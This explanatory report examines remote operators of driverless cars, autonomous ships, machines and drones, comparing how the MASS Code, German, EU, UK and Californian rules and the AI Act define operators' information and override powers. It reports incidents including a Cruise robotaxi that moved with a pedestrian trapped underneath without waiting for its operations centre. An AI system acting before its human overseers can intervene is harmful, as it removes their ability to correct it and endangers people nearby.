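# Remote operators of autonomous systems: the information they need and their power to override

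## Remote operators and what they are asked to do

A remote operator is a person who supervises, advises or controls an autonomous system from another place. The system may be a ship, a road vehicle, a drone or a mobile machine such as a mining truck. Software does the steering, and the operator can step in, usually from a remote operations centre, which may be in another state or country. Rules and engineering guidance for such systems tend to specify that the operator should have enough information to analyse the situation without relying only on the system's own conclusions. They also tend to specify that the operator should be able to override the system, start corrective action at any time and answer the system's requests.

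On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, was coming the other way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi's software sent the company's remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and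 it has not yet determined a probable cause.

The remote operator's job grew out of work done inside test cars, which used to carry a safety driver, ready to take the wheel, and a test assistant, who monitored the software's displays. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) studied what it would take to move both people out of the car. They knew of no trial on British public roads without a safety driver on board. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, with about 70 remote operators on duty at any moment.

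### Who controls the motion, and who starts the exchange

Job titles don't reliably indicate what a remote operator does. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found that standards bodies and companies used the terms inconsistently, and there is still no common vocabulary. Waymo used the term "fleet response" in 2024 but "Remote Assistance" by 2026, and its competitor Zoox employs "TeleGuidance tacticians". It is more useful to ask who controls the vehicle's motion and who starts the exchange.

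In remote driving, the operator directly steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle in real time. Seven US companies, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. Only Tesla said that its operators sometimes drive. Tesla treats this as a last resort for moving a stuck car. The operator can take control only when the car is traveling at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits its speed to 10 mph.

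Remote driving at low speed can still end in a collision. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis by the news site Electrek of Tesla's reports to the federal road-safety regulator. The article lists five collisions that followed a remote takeover, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph, one with a construction barrier at 9 mph and one with a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so outsiders cannot calculate a collision rate from these five cases.

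In remote assistance, the software still controls the vehicle's motion. The operator gives information, advice or permission, normally after a system request, which is a message requesting one of these or a takeover. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly arranged traffic cones at a construction site. The software sends the operator a question about which lane the cones are meant to close and incorporates the answer into its own plan. In harder cases, the operator can request a particular lane or propose a path. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car does more before contacting the operator. In a blocked pick-up area, it stops and sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round the blockage. Both companies design the software to check the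 operator's suggestion against its own sensor data before acting on it.

Some remote tasks come close to driving. Waymo has built a tool that would let a specially trained operator make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

In remote supervision the software again controls the motion, but the operator watches and may intervene without being asked. Someone ashore who follows a ship along its route and can order it to slow down is a remote supervisor. Remote safety drivers are too. According to Kalaiyarasan and colleagues, the British code of practice for trials allows them if they have the same level of oversight as a safety driver in the car. The American robotaxi companies mostly do not work this way. Waymo says that its operators do not continuously monitor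 any vehicle. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one, and Zoox's monitor the fleet but take no part in the driving until they receive a request. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that its operator is "incapable of overriding the vehicle".

The general requirement that an operator be able to start corrective action at any time (any step that ends or limits a danger, from a stop command to a full takeover) fits a remote supervisor. Much of the best-documented practice on American roads gives the operator a different and narrower job.

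The line between assistance and driving is also less firm than the companies suggest in their letters. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, lists judgements that an assistant may have to make: whether a shape ahead is a person or a trick of the light, when the car may enter the opposing lane to pass an obstruction, and whether it is safe to move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. He draws the line by whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, not by whether the operator has a steering wheel. He cites a January 2024 incident in which a Waymo car went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator, and a moped rider with a green light fell.

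The companies' answer is that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office replied that the Austin bus casts doubt on this. On physical control the companies have a point, and the distinction is worth keeping, because a delay on the link is a much bigger problem for someone who is braking by hand than for someone who is answering a question. On who makes the decision, Koopman seems to be right. The car in Austin had stopped, correctly, and it moved off after a wrong answer. (Whether that makes the operator a driver in law is a separate dispute.)

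### Situational awareness

Operators in every role need situational awareness. In the standard account, from 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

For an operator ashore looking after a small cargo ship, the first level might be seeing a radar echo off the starboard bow, with its speed and heading. The second would be recognising the echo as a ferry on a crossing course and knowing that the collision regulations require the cargo ship to give way. The third would be working out that the two will meet in about eight minutes unless the cargo ship turns or slows. For the car in Austin, the first level was the flashing lights and the stop arms. The second was that the bus was loading children and traffic had to wait. The third was the chance that a child would step into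 the road as the car came past.

Each level depends on the one below it, so the same wrong answer can have different causes. The operator in Novi may not have seen the stop arms, or may have seen them and misunderstood them. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it combined two questions, and a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish the cause. The remedy would be a better picture in the first case, better training in the second and a better question in the third.

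### Operational design domain and fallback state

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a coastal cargo ship, it might be one route between two harbours, in waves below a certain height and with visibility above a certain distance. For a robotaxi, it is a set of mapped districts, with limits on the type of road and perhaps on the weather. A company can narrow the domain later. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported that Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide after California regulators had banned its cars from the state's freeways, which left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

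Many requests for help come from well inside this domain. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But the software sometimes asked an operator to confirm before a car crossed. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the late replies added to the congestion.

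A fallback state, known in road rules as a minimal risk condition, is a predefined safer state that a system enters when it cannot continue normally. For a car, it is generally a stop, preferably out of the traffic. Aurora says that if no operator responds to a request, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Motional designs its cars to come to a controlled stop if the connection drops. A ship has no roadside to stop at, and with its engines off it drifts with the wind and current. Its fallback state may be to hold position under power, to anchor where the depth allows, or to slow down and keep to open water, and the best choice may change several times along one route.

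The fallback state is called safer only in comparison with carrying on. A car stopped in a lane is unlikely to hit anything, but it obstructs other traffic. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure, and he attributed the trouble in San Francisco to an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. The manoeuvre into the fallback state can also do harm. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath, because its software had misdiagnosed the crash. According to Koopman, the car had alerted its operations centre but did not wait for a response.

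### Why information and power need each other

The Cruise case is also the clearest example of a remote centre having information without the power to act on it. The centre had the alert, but its operators had no chance to intervene before the car moved.

An operator with only weak control is not much better off, because giving a vehicle advice is slow when it has to move at once. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a local police officer got into the car and drove it away.

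Operators who can override the software but lack information about the scene fail in a different way. Suppose an operator's screen shows only the software's own drawing of the scene, and the software has classified the school bus as a parked lorry. The operator can hold the car or release it with a click, but the only evidence available is the classification that needs checking. Agreeing with the software would not independently confirm the classification, and disagreeing would be a guess. Waymo's operators can also see live feeds from the exterior cameras, which they can rewind, next to a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The operator in Novi presumably had such tools and still gave the wrong answer, so supplying the information is necessary but does not guarantee that the operator takes it in.

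In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an operator in Novi helped after the impact by calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions to move to the kerb.

### The supervision loop

Remote operation is a loop. Cameras, radar and other sensors on the vehicle record its surroundings, and a data link carries part of that record to a display in the operations centre. The operator judges the situation and either responds to a request from the system or intervenes without one, for instance with an override, which means taking over a function that the system is performing or cancelling its decision. The vehicle then moves, stops or stays where it is, the scene changes, and the sensors record the new scene.

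The three roles use the loop differently. A remote driver repeats it continuously, and every command depends on an up-to-date picture. In remote assistance, the system sends a request before the operator makes a judgement. The request limits that judgement to one question, so the operator may never look at anything the question leaves out. A remote supervisor gets no such prompt and has to notice the problem first, which requires a display that runs all the time and continued attention to it.

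The failures in the cases so far happened at different stages. Cruise's software misread its own sensor data, and the car moved before a person could correct it. In Austin the fault was in what the display showed, how the operator judged it, or both. In San Francisco the answers to the requests came too late.

The last stage, between the operator's instruction and its effect, is easy to overlook. Waymo cites a case in which an operator proposed a path, but the software held the car back until the road was clear because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The software's check corrected advice that no longer fitted the scene, but it could also hold up a correct instruction when the software has misread the scene, which is when the operator's instruction matters most.

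## What the rules require in different sectors

Different authorities set the rules for ships, cars, mobile machines and drones, and the rules differ on what information operators must receive and what they may and may not do. Waymo designed its software to hold a car back when an operator's advice looks unsafe. German law makes a similar check compulsory, requiring a driverless car to refuse an operator's instruction if following it would endanger people. The international code for autonomous ships instead tends towards letting the operator take control at any time.

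### Ships: the MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for merchant shipping, sets out the most detailed requirements for ships in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and the Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and the remote operations centres that serve them. It applies where the flag state's maritime administration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions say what "should" happen.

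Under paragraph 8.7 of the Code, remote operators and any crew responsible for managing the ship should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override. Operators verify decisions "as appropriate" and override "if required", but the Code does not specify who decides when verification is appropriate or an override is required. Presumably the company proposes an answer and the flag state accepts or rejects it.

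Paragraph 8.7.2 is much stricter. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". This makes more sense as a requirement for the design of the whole operation than as a literal standard for operators. It would mean that a company should not give the software a task that the people responsible could not finish. No operator could meet the literal standard, since a person who takes over two minutes before a collision takes on whatever risk has already built up. Under paragraph 8.7.3, every ship should also have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever the ship's mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is.

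The Code's most direct provision on information is paragraph 8.7.4, which says operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and control the ship's functions, either directly or as supervisors. The Code uses similar language for changes of command and watch, where the new master or operator has to learn the state of the ship before becoming responsible for it. A company can guarantee ample time for a planned handover, but not when the steering develops a fault in a narrow channel. In that case the requirement helps only if the ship's operating limits keep it away from places where a fault would leave the operator no time to take over.

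Paragraph 10.7 sets matching requirements for the software. It lists four means of control, which are easier to follow with the coastal cargo ship that has to give way to a ferry:

- The operator should get accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, so the display has to show where the ferry is and how it is moving while there is still time to use the answer.
- The operator should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output and its performance at any time. If the software reports that it is giving way, the operator needs some way of checking that the ship is actually turning.
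- The operator should be able to take over, adjust or override the system in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption.
- The operator should be able to give timely input and direction, with feedback that confirms what the ship has done with an order.

A later chapter on remote operations adds some items that are easy to forget. Operators should know the state of the data link, which systems they can control and from where someone is currently exercising control. They should also know when the ship or the centre leaves its operational envelope, which is the Code's term for the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. (In the Code, an operational design domain belongs to a single system. One system can leave its domain while the ship stays safely within its envelope.)

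The Code places few limits on what operators may do. They may drive the ship, assist it or supervise it, but only one place may control the ship at a time. A company should not give an operator ashore any task that the operator cannot do safely from there or that the flag state reserves for people on board.

The Code sets no minimum warning time, does not list the camera and radar pictures an operator needs, and does not limit the number of ships per operator, although it mentions that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review. The company describes its arrangements in a concept of operations, supports them with a risk assessment, and seeks approval from the flag state. Two flag states could therefore have quite different standards for what information is sufficient.

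Paragraphs 8.7 and 10.7 of the Code apply in all cases. Paragraph 16.5, which deals more specifically with overriding the navigation system, is in a chapter that a flag state may agree to waive. A company might therefore persuade its flag state to drop the detailed override provision, but the general ability to override would remain.

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz identifies a "capability gap" as the main danger in this arrangement. A company can name a master and make that person responsible without providing the information, time, authority or means to do the job. He reads the Code as an attempt to prevent this, and argues that a person who only receives or confirms the system's output is not exercising oversight. The Code's text supports his reading, but it sets no numerical requirements, so it does little to stop a flag state that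 wants to approve a weak arrangement.

### How close the Code comes to "independent analysis"

The Code's provisions on oversight, software, navigation and remote operations do not use the words "independent analysis". The closest requirements are that operators be able to verify the system's decisions (8.7.1) and check the accuracy of its output at any time (10.7). One of the expected performances for navigation systems adds that the system should make the information it has obtained, and all its analysis, accessible "as necessary".

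The Code's provisions do not specify what an operator should compare an output with to verify it. An operator who sees the software's track of the ferry next to the radar picture it is based on can check whether the software has interpreted the echo sensibly, but if the radar is faulty, both displays will be wrong.

Elsewhere in the Code, IMO says that the means of overriding the navigation system should be independent of that system. It also says that the means of detecting a fire and the means of confirming it should be independent of each other, so that one faulty sensor can't both raise the alarm and confirm it. The Code doesn't ask for similar independence in the operator's picture of the traffic.

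The Code's definition of control divides a control action into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out, and it allows either a human or software to be the "agent" responsible. The concept of operations records how the ship's functions are divided between them. A company could therefore assign all the routine analysis to software, as long as a person could verify the result and override it. That person would not necessarily have done their own analysis.

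### Whether remote operation needs a human

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code is unclear about how much autonomy it allows. The Code defines autonomous functions as those that can work without human intervention, yet it requires human oversight and control. She also finds it unclear whether remote operation has to involve a person, or whether the systems on board and ashore could communicate without one. She writes that leaving people out would contradict IMO's claim that they are at the centre of maritime operations, but if a person has to be involved, the ship might not count as autonomous.

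Friedman worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public. The adopted version resolves some of this. A remote operator is "a qualified person", who needs seafaring qualifications and hours of rest, so a computer can't be one. Every ship also has a human master. But the definition of remote operation covers any functions and systems operated from outside the ship, without mentioning a person. Under the Code, companies should also record whether their human and software agents are on board or remote. A computer ashore could apparently adjust a ship's speed all day, provided that a human master was responsible and could step in.

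Under the Code, a function is autonomous if it can determine its actions without a human under specified conditions. That definition doesn't stop a human from interrupting the function, so the contradiction between autonomy and oversight seems less serious. The greater tension is in paragraph 8.7.2, because an operator who is always ready to take over has to pay attention, and a company that needs someone to pay attention to every ship saves less by moving the crew ashore.

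### The path to a binding code

IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Until then, governments and companies are supposed to try out the voluntary Code and report what they learn, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase.

These dates may well slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. The group also ran out of time to discuss the framework for the experience-building phase, so the Committee deferred it to its next session, MSC 112. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives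 the dates of that session as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the framework is still undecided.

The Committee postponed Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code until the experience-building phase. Detailed guidance on training and watchkeeping will also come in that phase, with binding standards to follow. The provisions in 8.7 depend on what people can take in from a screen and how quickly they can act on it, so the Code gives the least detail where remote operators need it most. Neves da Luz would like the phase to include attempted overrides under time pressure, which would provide some evidence of what "ample time" means.

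### Germany: approving a manoeuvre

Germany gives the remote operator a much narrower role. Its Road Traffic Act (StVG) has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The Act requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), which it defines as a natural person.

*Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper by the consultancy Rödl & Partner, described the powers of the technical supervision when the law was still a draft. This person can approve a manoeuvre, specify one, or deactivate the vehicle. The vehicle plans and carries out all the driving itself, and the technical supervision only authorises its plan.

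Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane, and the only way round it is across a solid white line. Sections 1e and 1f of the Act then produce roughly this sequence:

1. The vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it enters its fallback state, typically by stopping with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the technical supervision, such as crossing the line at low speed, and supplies the data needed to assess them.
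3. The technical supervision assesses the proposal and releases the vehicle to carry it out, if the data permit an assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle drives the manoeuvre itself.

If the vehicle can't work out a plan itself, the technical supervision may specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle has to check this instruction and stay in its fallback state if following it would endanger people. The operator can therefore never force a manoeuvre that the software considers dangerous, even if the software is wrong. The operator can always deactivate the driving function, after which the vehicle returns to its fallback state.

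The duty to assess comes closest to requiring independent analysis under German law. A 2021 committee text from the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, requires the technical supervision (the remote operator) to "assess" (*bewerten*) an alternative manoeuvre proposed by the vehicle before releasing the vehicle to carry it out, so just clicking "accept" is not enough. But the data for the assessment come from the same vehicle, and if its sensors have missed a cyclist, the operator may have no way to find out.

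Germany's detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), an ordinance the legislature last amended in May 2026. Section 3 requires the vehicle to recognise people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks, predict how others will move and then choose a suitable manoeuvre. These tasks are close to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. The operator needs enough awareness to judge one proposal at a time.

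Under the ordinance, anyone applying to use an operating area must prove that the operator can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres there "at all times" (*zu jeder Zeit*). An application could therefore fail because of a dead spot in the mobile network, even if the vehicle would stop safely when it lost the connection. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must provide the proof. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that the law as a whole puts responsibility on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person could hardly meet the keeper's duties.

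Germany has separate rules for remote driving. A five-year trial ordinance, in force since December 2025, allows a person outside a vehicle to steer and brake it. That person is legally a driver, unlike someone who provides technical supervision.

### The EU and the United Nations

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows for a "remote intervention operator". As adopted in 2022, it lets the operator activate or deactivate the automated driving system, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The automated system keeps the driving task throughout, so the operator provides remote assistance and may not drive.

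The best-known UN rule on automated driving, Regulation No. 157, has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways with a driver in the seat. The system alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and the driver can override it at any time by steering or braking. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car. The driver can take full control but, unlike a remote operator, is already in the car and can feel it move. In January 2026 UN experts completed a draft for automated driving systems in general, including those without a driver on board, and sent it to a vote in June.

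### Britain and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company therefore can't use a remote safety driver to make up for weak software and still call the vehicle self-driving.

If no one in the vehicle can take charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under the Act, this operator is an organisation with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves most decisions about what the operator's staff must see and may do to secondary rules. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

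Under the testing regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in 2018, a remote operator for a driverless test car holds the right licence, engages and monitors the vehicle, and can talk to the passengers. The operator does not have to be able to drive the vehicle remotely. The company must maintain a link that reports the car's location and status. In 2025 the department proposed a rewrite that treats remote driving and remote assistance as separate jobs.

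From 1 July 2026, state law AB 1777 also requires driverless cars to have a voice link through which emergency workers at the scene can speak to a remote operator. Companies must direct their vehicles away from an area within two minutes of an official message. These duties might have helped when the robotaxi blocked an ambulance in Austin. They don't give the operator a general power to override the car, so they still allow remote assistance.

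### Mobile machines

EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as those used in warehouses, on farms and on building sites. It replaces an older directive that had few provisions for them. A machine of this kind that needs supervision must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance and give limited orders.

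The regulation allows the supervisor to use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can't use it to steer the machine around a pile of bricks, for example.

The supervisor must receive information that gives a full and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The information must also alert the supervisor to present or imminent dangers that require intervention. The permitted orders should work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or indirectly (such as through a camera), and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

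It is sensible to pair the power to start a machine with a camera view. Starting a machine is dangerous if someone is standing behind it, and the view lets the supervisor notice that person even when the software has not. In this respect the regulation supports independent judgement better than the MASS Code does, although it gives the supervisor much less power to act on that judgement.

### Drones

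Aviation law requires the most of remote operators. The EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting the flight safely. When a drone flies automatically, the pilot does this by monitoring its course and remaining able to intervene and change it at any time. American rules for small drones similarly require the pilot in command to be able to direct the aircraft. In the terms used for ships and cars, the pilot of an automatic drone is a remote supervisor with full power to take over.

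EU Implementing Regulation 2019/947 defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the drone flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. A pre-programmed survey flight is therefore automatic if the pilot can interrupt it and autonomous if not. The EU's aviation safety agency excludes autonomous flights from the "open" category, where operators need no prior authorisation. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, a ship's navigation can be autonomous while a master ashore remains able to take over.

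### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They should be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

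Most of the other rules are written as if a person with enough information and power will judge well. Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to agree with a machine too readily, which may affect even a well-informed remote operator, though asking operators to remain aware of the bias is a weak remedy.

Article 14 applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Act leaves motor vehicles, civil aviation (including drones) and marine equipment mainly to their own product laws, and Article 14 does not apply directly to AI systems that are high-risk because of those laws. The European Commission must, however, take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Autonomous ships are slightly less clear-cut because the exception covers marine equipment rather than ships as such, but ship navigation is not on the Act's separate list of high-risk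 uses either. That list does include safety components for managing road traffic, so Article 14 could cover the software that controls a city's traffic lights.

Where the article does apply, it will take effect later than planned. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

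### Full takeover, or stopping and approving

| Rule | Status | What the operator receives | What the operator may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (ships) | Voluntary since 1 July 2026; binding version planned for 2032 | Ample time and sufficient information; means to verify outputs | Verify, intervene, override, take over | Control from one place at a time |
| German StVG and AFGBV (road) | In force | A proposed manoeuvre and the data to assess it | Release or specify a manoeuvre; deactivate | No driving; the vehicle refuses dangerous instructions |
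| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (road) | In force | Depends on the approved safety concept | Confirm a manoeuvre at standstill; request a stop or a slow move | No driving |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (road) | Full implementation planned for late 2027 | Largely left to secondary rules | Detect and respond to problems | A vehicle that needs someone ready to intervene at once is not self-driving |
| California (road) | Testing rules of 2018, rewrite proposed in 2025; AB 1777 duties since July 2026 | Location, status and a voice link | Communicate; driving is optional | No general power to override |
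| EU Regulation 2023/1230 (machines) | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Full and accurate view of the machine and its area; alerts | Stop, start, send to a safe position | No other orders |
| EU drone rules | In force | Enough to monitor the course | Change the course at any time | If the pilot can't intervene, stricter categories apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Override an output; stop the system | Does not apply directly to cars, drones or marine equipment |

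The rules differ mainly in how much control they give the operator. The MASS Code and the drone rules expect the operator to be able to take over fully, while the machinery regulation and the German and EU rules for driverless vehicles limit the operator to stopping the machine or approving what it proposes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act falls between the two, since it requires a power to override outputs but would accept a stop button as the means of intervening.

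The split probably depends more on what happens when the machine stops than on how much each regulator trusts software. A halted warehouse vehicle or a car that has pulled off the road is usually safe, so regulators can treat stopping as the remedy for most problems and give the operator little else. A ship that stops can drift and a drone that stops can fall, so somebody may have to keep controlling them until the danger is over.

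## What information the operator needs

The MASS Code calls for the operator to have "sufficient information", and what is sufficient depends on what the operator has to decide. A list of the information an operator needs therefore has to start from a list of the operator's decisions. For example, an operator choosing when to turn away from a ferry needs to know the ferry's speed but not the temperature of the engine's cooling water, which matters when deciding whether the ship can keep up full power for another hour.

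### Working back from the decisions

The usual way to determine what information operators need is goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed alongside her account of situational awareness. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal into the decisions it involves, and asks what a person needs to know to make each decision well. The analyst asks about the job rather than the existing equipment, because operators otherwise tend to list whatever is already on their screens.

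When a ferry is crossing from the coastal cargo ship's starboard side, the operator's goal is to pass it safely. To decide whether the cargo ship must give way, the operator needs to know the ferry's bearing and heading, and whether it is an ordinary vessel under power. To decide which manoeuvre to make and when, the operator needs to know how close the ships will come and whether there is deep, empty water to turn into. To judge whether the manoeuvre is working, the operator needs the cargo ship's own heading and some sign that the gap between the ships is opening.

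The basic method produces a list of facts like these. A designer also has to know how accurate and how recent each fact must be, and how often the display must refresh it, because those requirements determine which sensors and what kind of data link the ship needs.

The information the operator needs also depends on what the software does with the operator's input. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) uses this as the main criterion for distinguishing remote driving from remote assistance. If the software treats the input as advice and keeps checking the road itself, the operator mostly needs the facts relevant to one question. An operator whose steering commands go straight to the wheels continuously needs everything a driver needs.

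### The ferry encounter in numbers

Suppose the cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots. The ferry is 2.2 nautical miles to the east and 1.6 to the north, heading west at 16 knots. Relative to the cargo ship, the ferry's position **r** is (2.2, 1.6), and its velocity **v** is (−16, −12), because the ferry moves west at 16 knots and the cargo ship's northward motion makes it appear to move south at 12. The relative speed is √(16² + 12²), or 20 knots.

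The closest point of approach is the point at which the two ships will be nearest to each other if both keep their course and speed. The time until they reach it is:

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = (2.2 × 16 + 1.6 × 12) / 400 = 0.136 hours, or about 8 minutes

The distance between them at that moment is:

d = |r₁v₂ − r₂v₁| / |**v**| = |2.2 × (−12) − 1.6 × (−16)| / 20 = 0.04 nautical miles, or about 74 metres

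The two ships are each about 100 metres long, so if their antennas pass 74 metres apart, the ships will collide or nearly collide. The cargo ship has to give way. If it turns 60 degrees to starboard two minutes from now, the same calculation gives a passing distance of about 0.8 nautical miles (ignoring the time the ship takes to turn).

If the picture reaches the operator 10 seconds late and the ships are closing at 20 knots (10.3 metres per second), the ferry is about 103 metres closer than the screen shows. While the ships are still about 5 kilometres apart, that error is 2 per cent of the distance and shouldn't change the decision. When they are 500 metres apart, it is a fifth of the distance, and the delay uses up 10 of the last 49 seconds.

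The calculated passing distance can be wrong when the two ships' positions differ in age. If both positions are 10 seconds old, the calculated distance is still 74 metres, and only the time is wrong. But if the cargo ship's position is current and the ferry's is 10 seconds old, the screen puts the ferry 82 metres too far east and the calculated distance rises to 123 metres. Every item therefore needs a time stamp so that the software can adjust them all to the same moment before calculating.

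A wrong speed does more harm than either kind of delay. If the display shows the ferry's speed as 14 knots instead of 16, the calculated passing distance becomes about 400 metres, and a near-certain collision looks like a tight but possible pass. At this range, the operator would gain more from a better speed estimate than from a faster link. This holds only while the ferry keeps its course and speed, since old positions can't show a turn it has just begun.

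With these results, a designer could fill in the requirements roughly as follows. The values are illustrative and do not come from any rule.

| Decision | Facts it turns on | Accuracy | Oldest acceptable | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the cargo ship give way? | Ferry's bearing, heading and type | Heading within 5° | 30 seconds | Every 10 seconds |
| Which manoeuvre, and when? | Closest approach; depth and traffic to starboard | Ferry's speed within half a knot; depth within half a metre | 10 seconds for traffic | Every 3 seconds for traffic |
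| Is the turn working? | Own heading and rate of turn; change in closest approach | Own heading within 1° | 2 seconds | Every second |

The half-knot limit keeps the error in the passing distance below 100 metres in this encounter. The data in the last row must be the freshest because the operator is checking whether the rudder has failed to respond, and any wait for an update delays the next attempt.

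### A test of whether the information is enough

Information is sufficient for a decision if a competent operator using it makes the same choice as one with full access to the scene, in all but a stated share of cases. This is a more direct test than measuring the data's accuracy, which does not establish that a person can make the right decision with the data.

For the question the robotaxi in Austin sent, a tester could collect several hundred recordings of large vehicles at the roadside, including school buses with and without their signals on. One group of operators would get every camera at full resolution, with replays and no time limit, to approximate full access. A second group would see only the working display and have only as much time as the job allows. The tester would then count how often the two groups' answers differed.

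A wrong "No" can send the car past children who are getting on a bus, which is far worse than delaying a passenger by a minute or two with a wrong "Yes". Each error rate therefore needs its own limit, and a low limit takes many trials to confirm. If 300 recordings of buses with active signals produce no wrong "No", the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Even a rate slightly below 1 per cent may be far too high for a large fleet that meets school buses every morning.

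Operators with full access will also sometimes disagree with each other. If they differ in 3 per cent of cases, nobody should expect a lower rate with the display, so the tester has to measure their rate of disagreement first.

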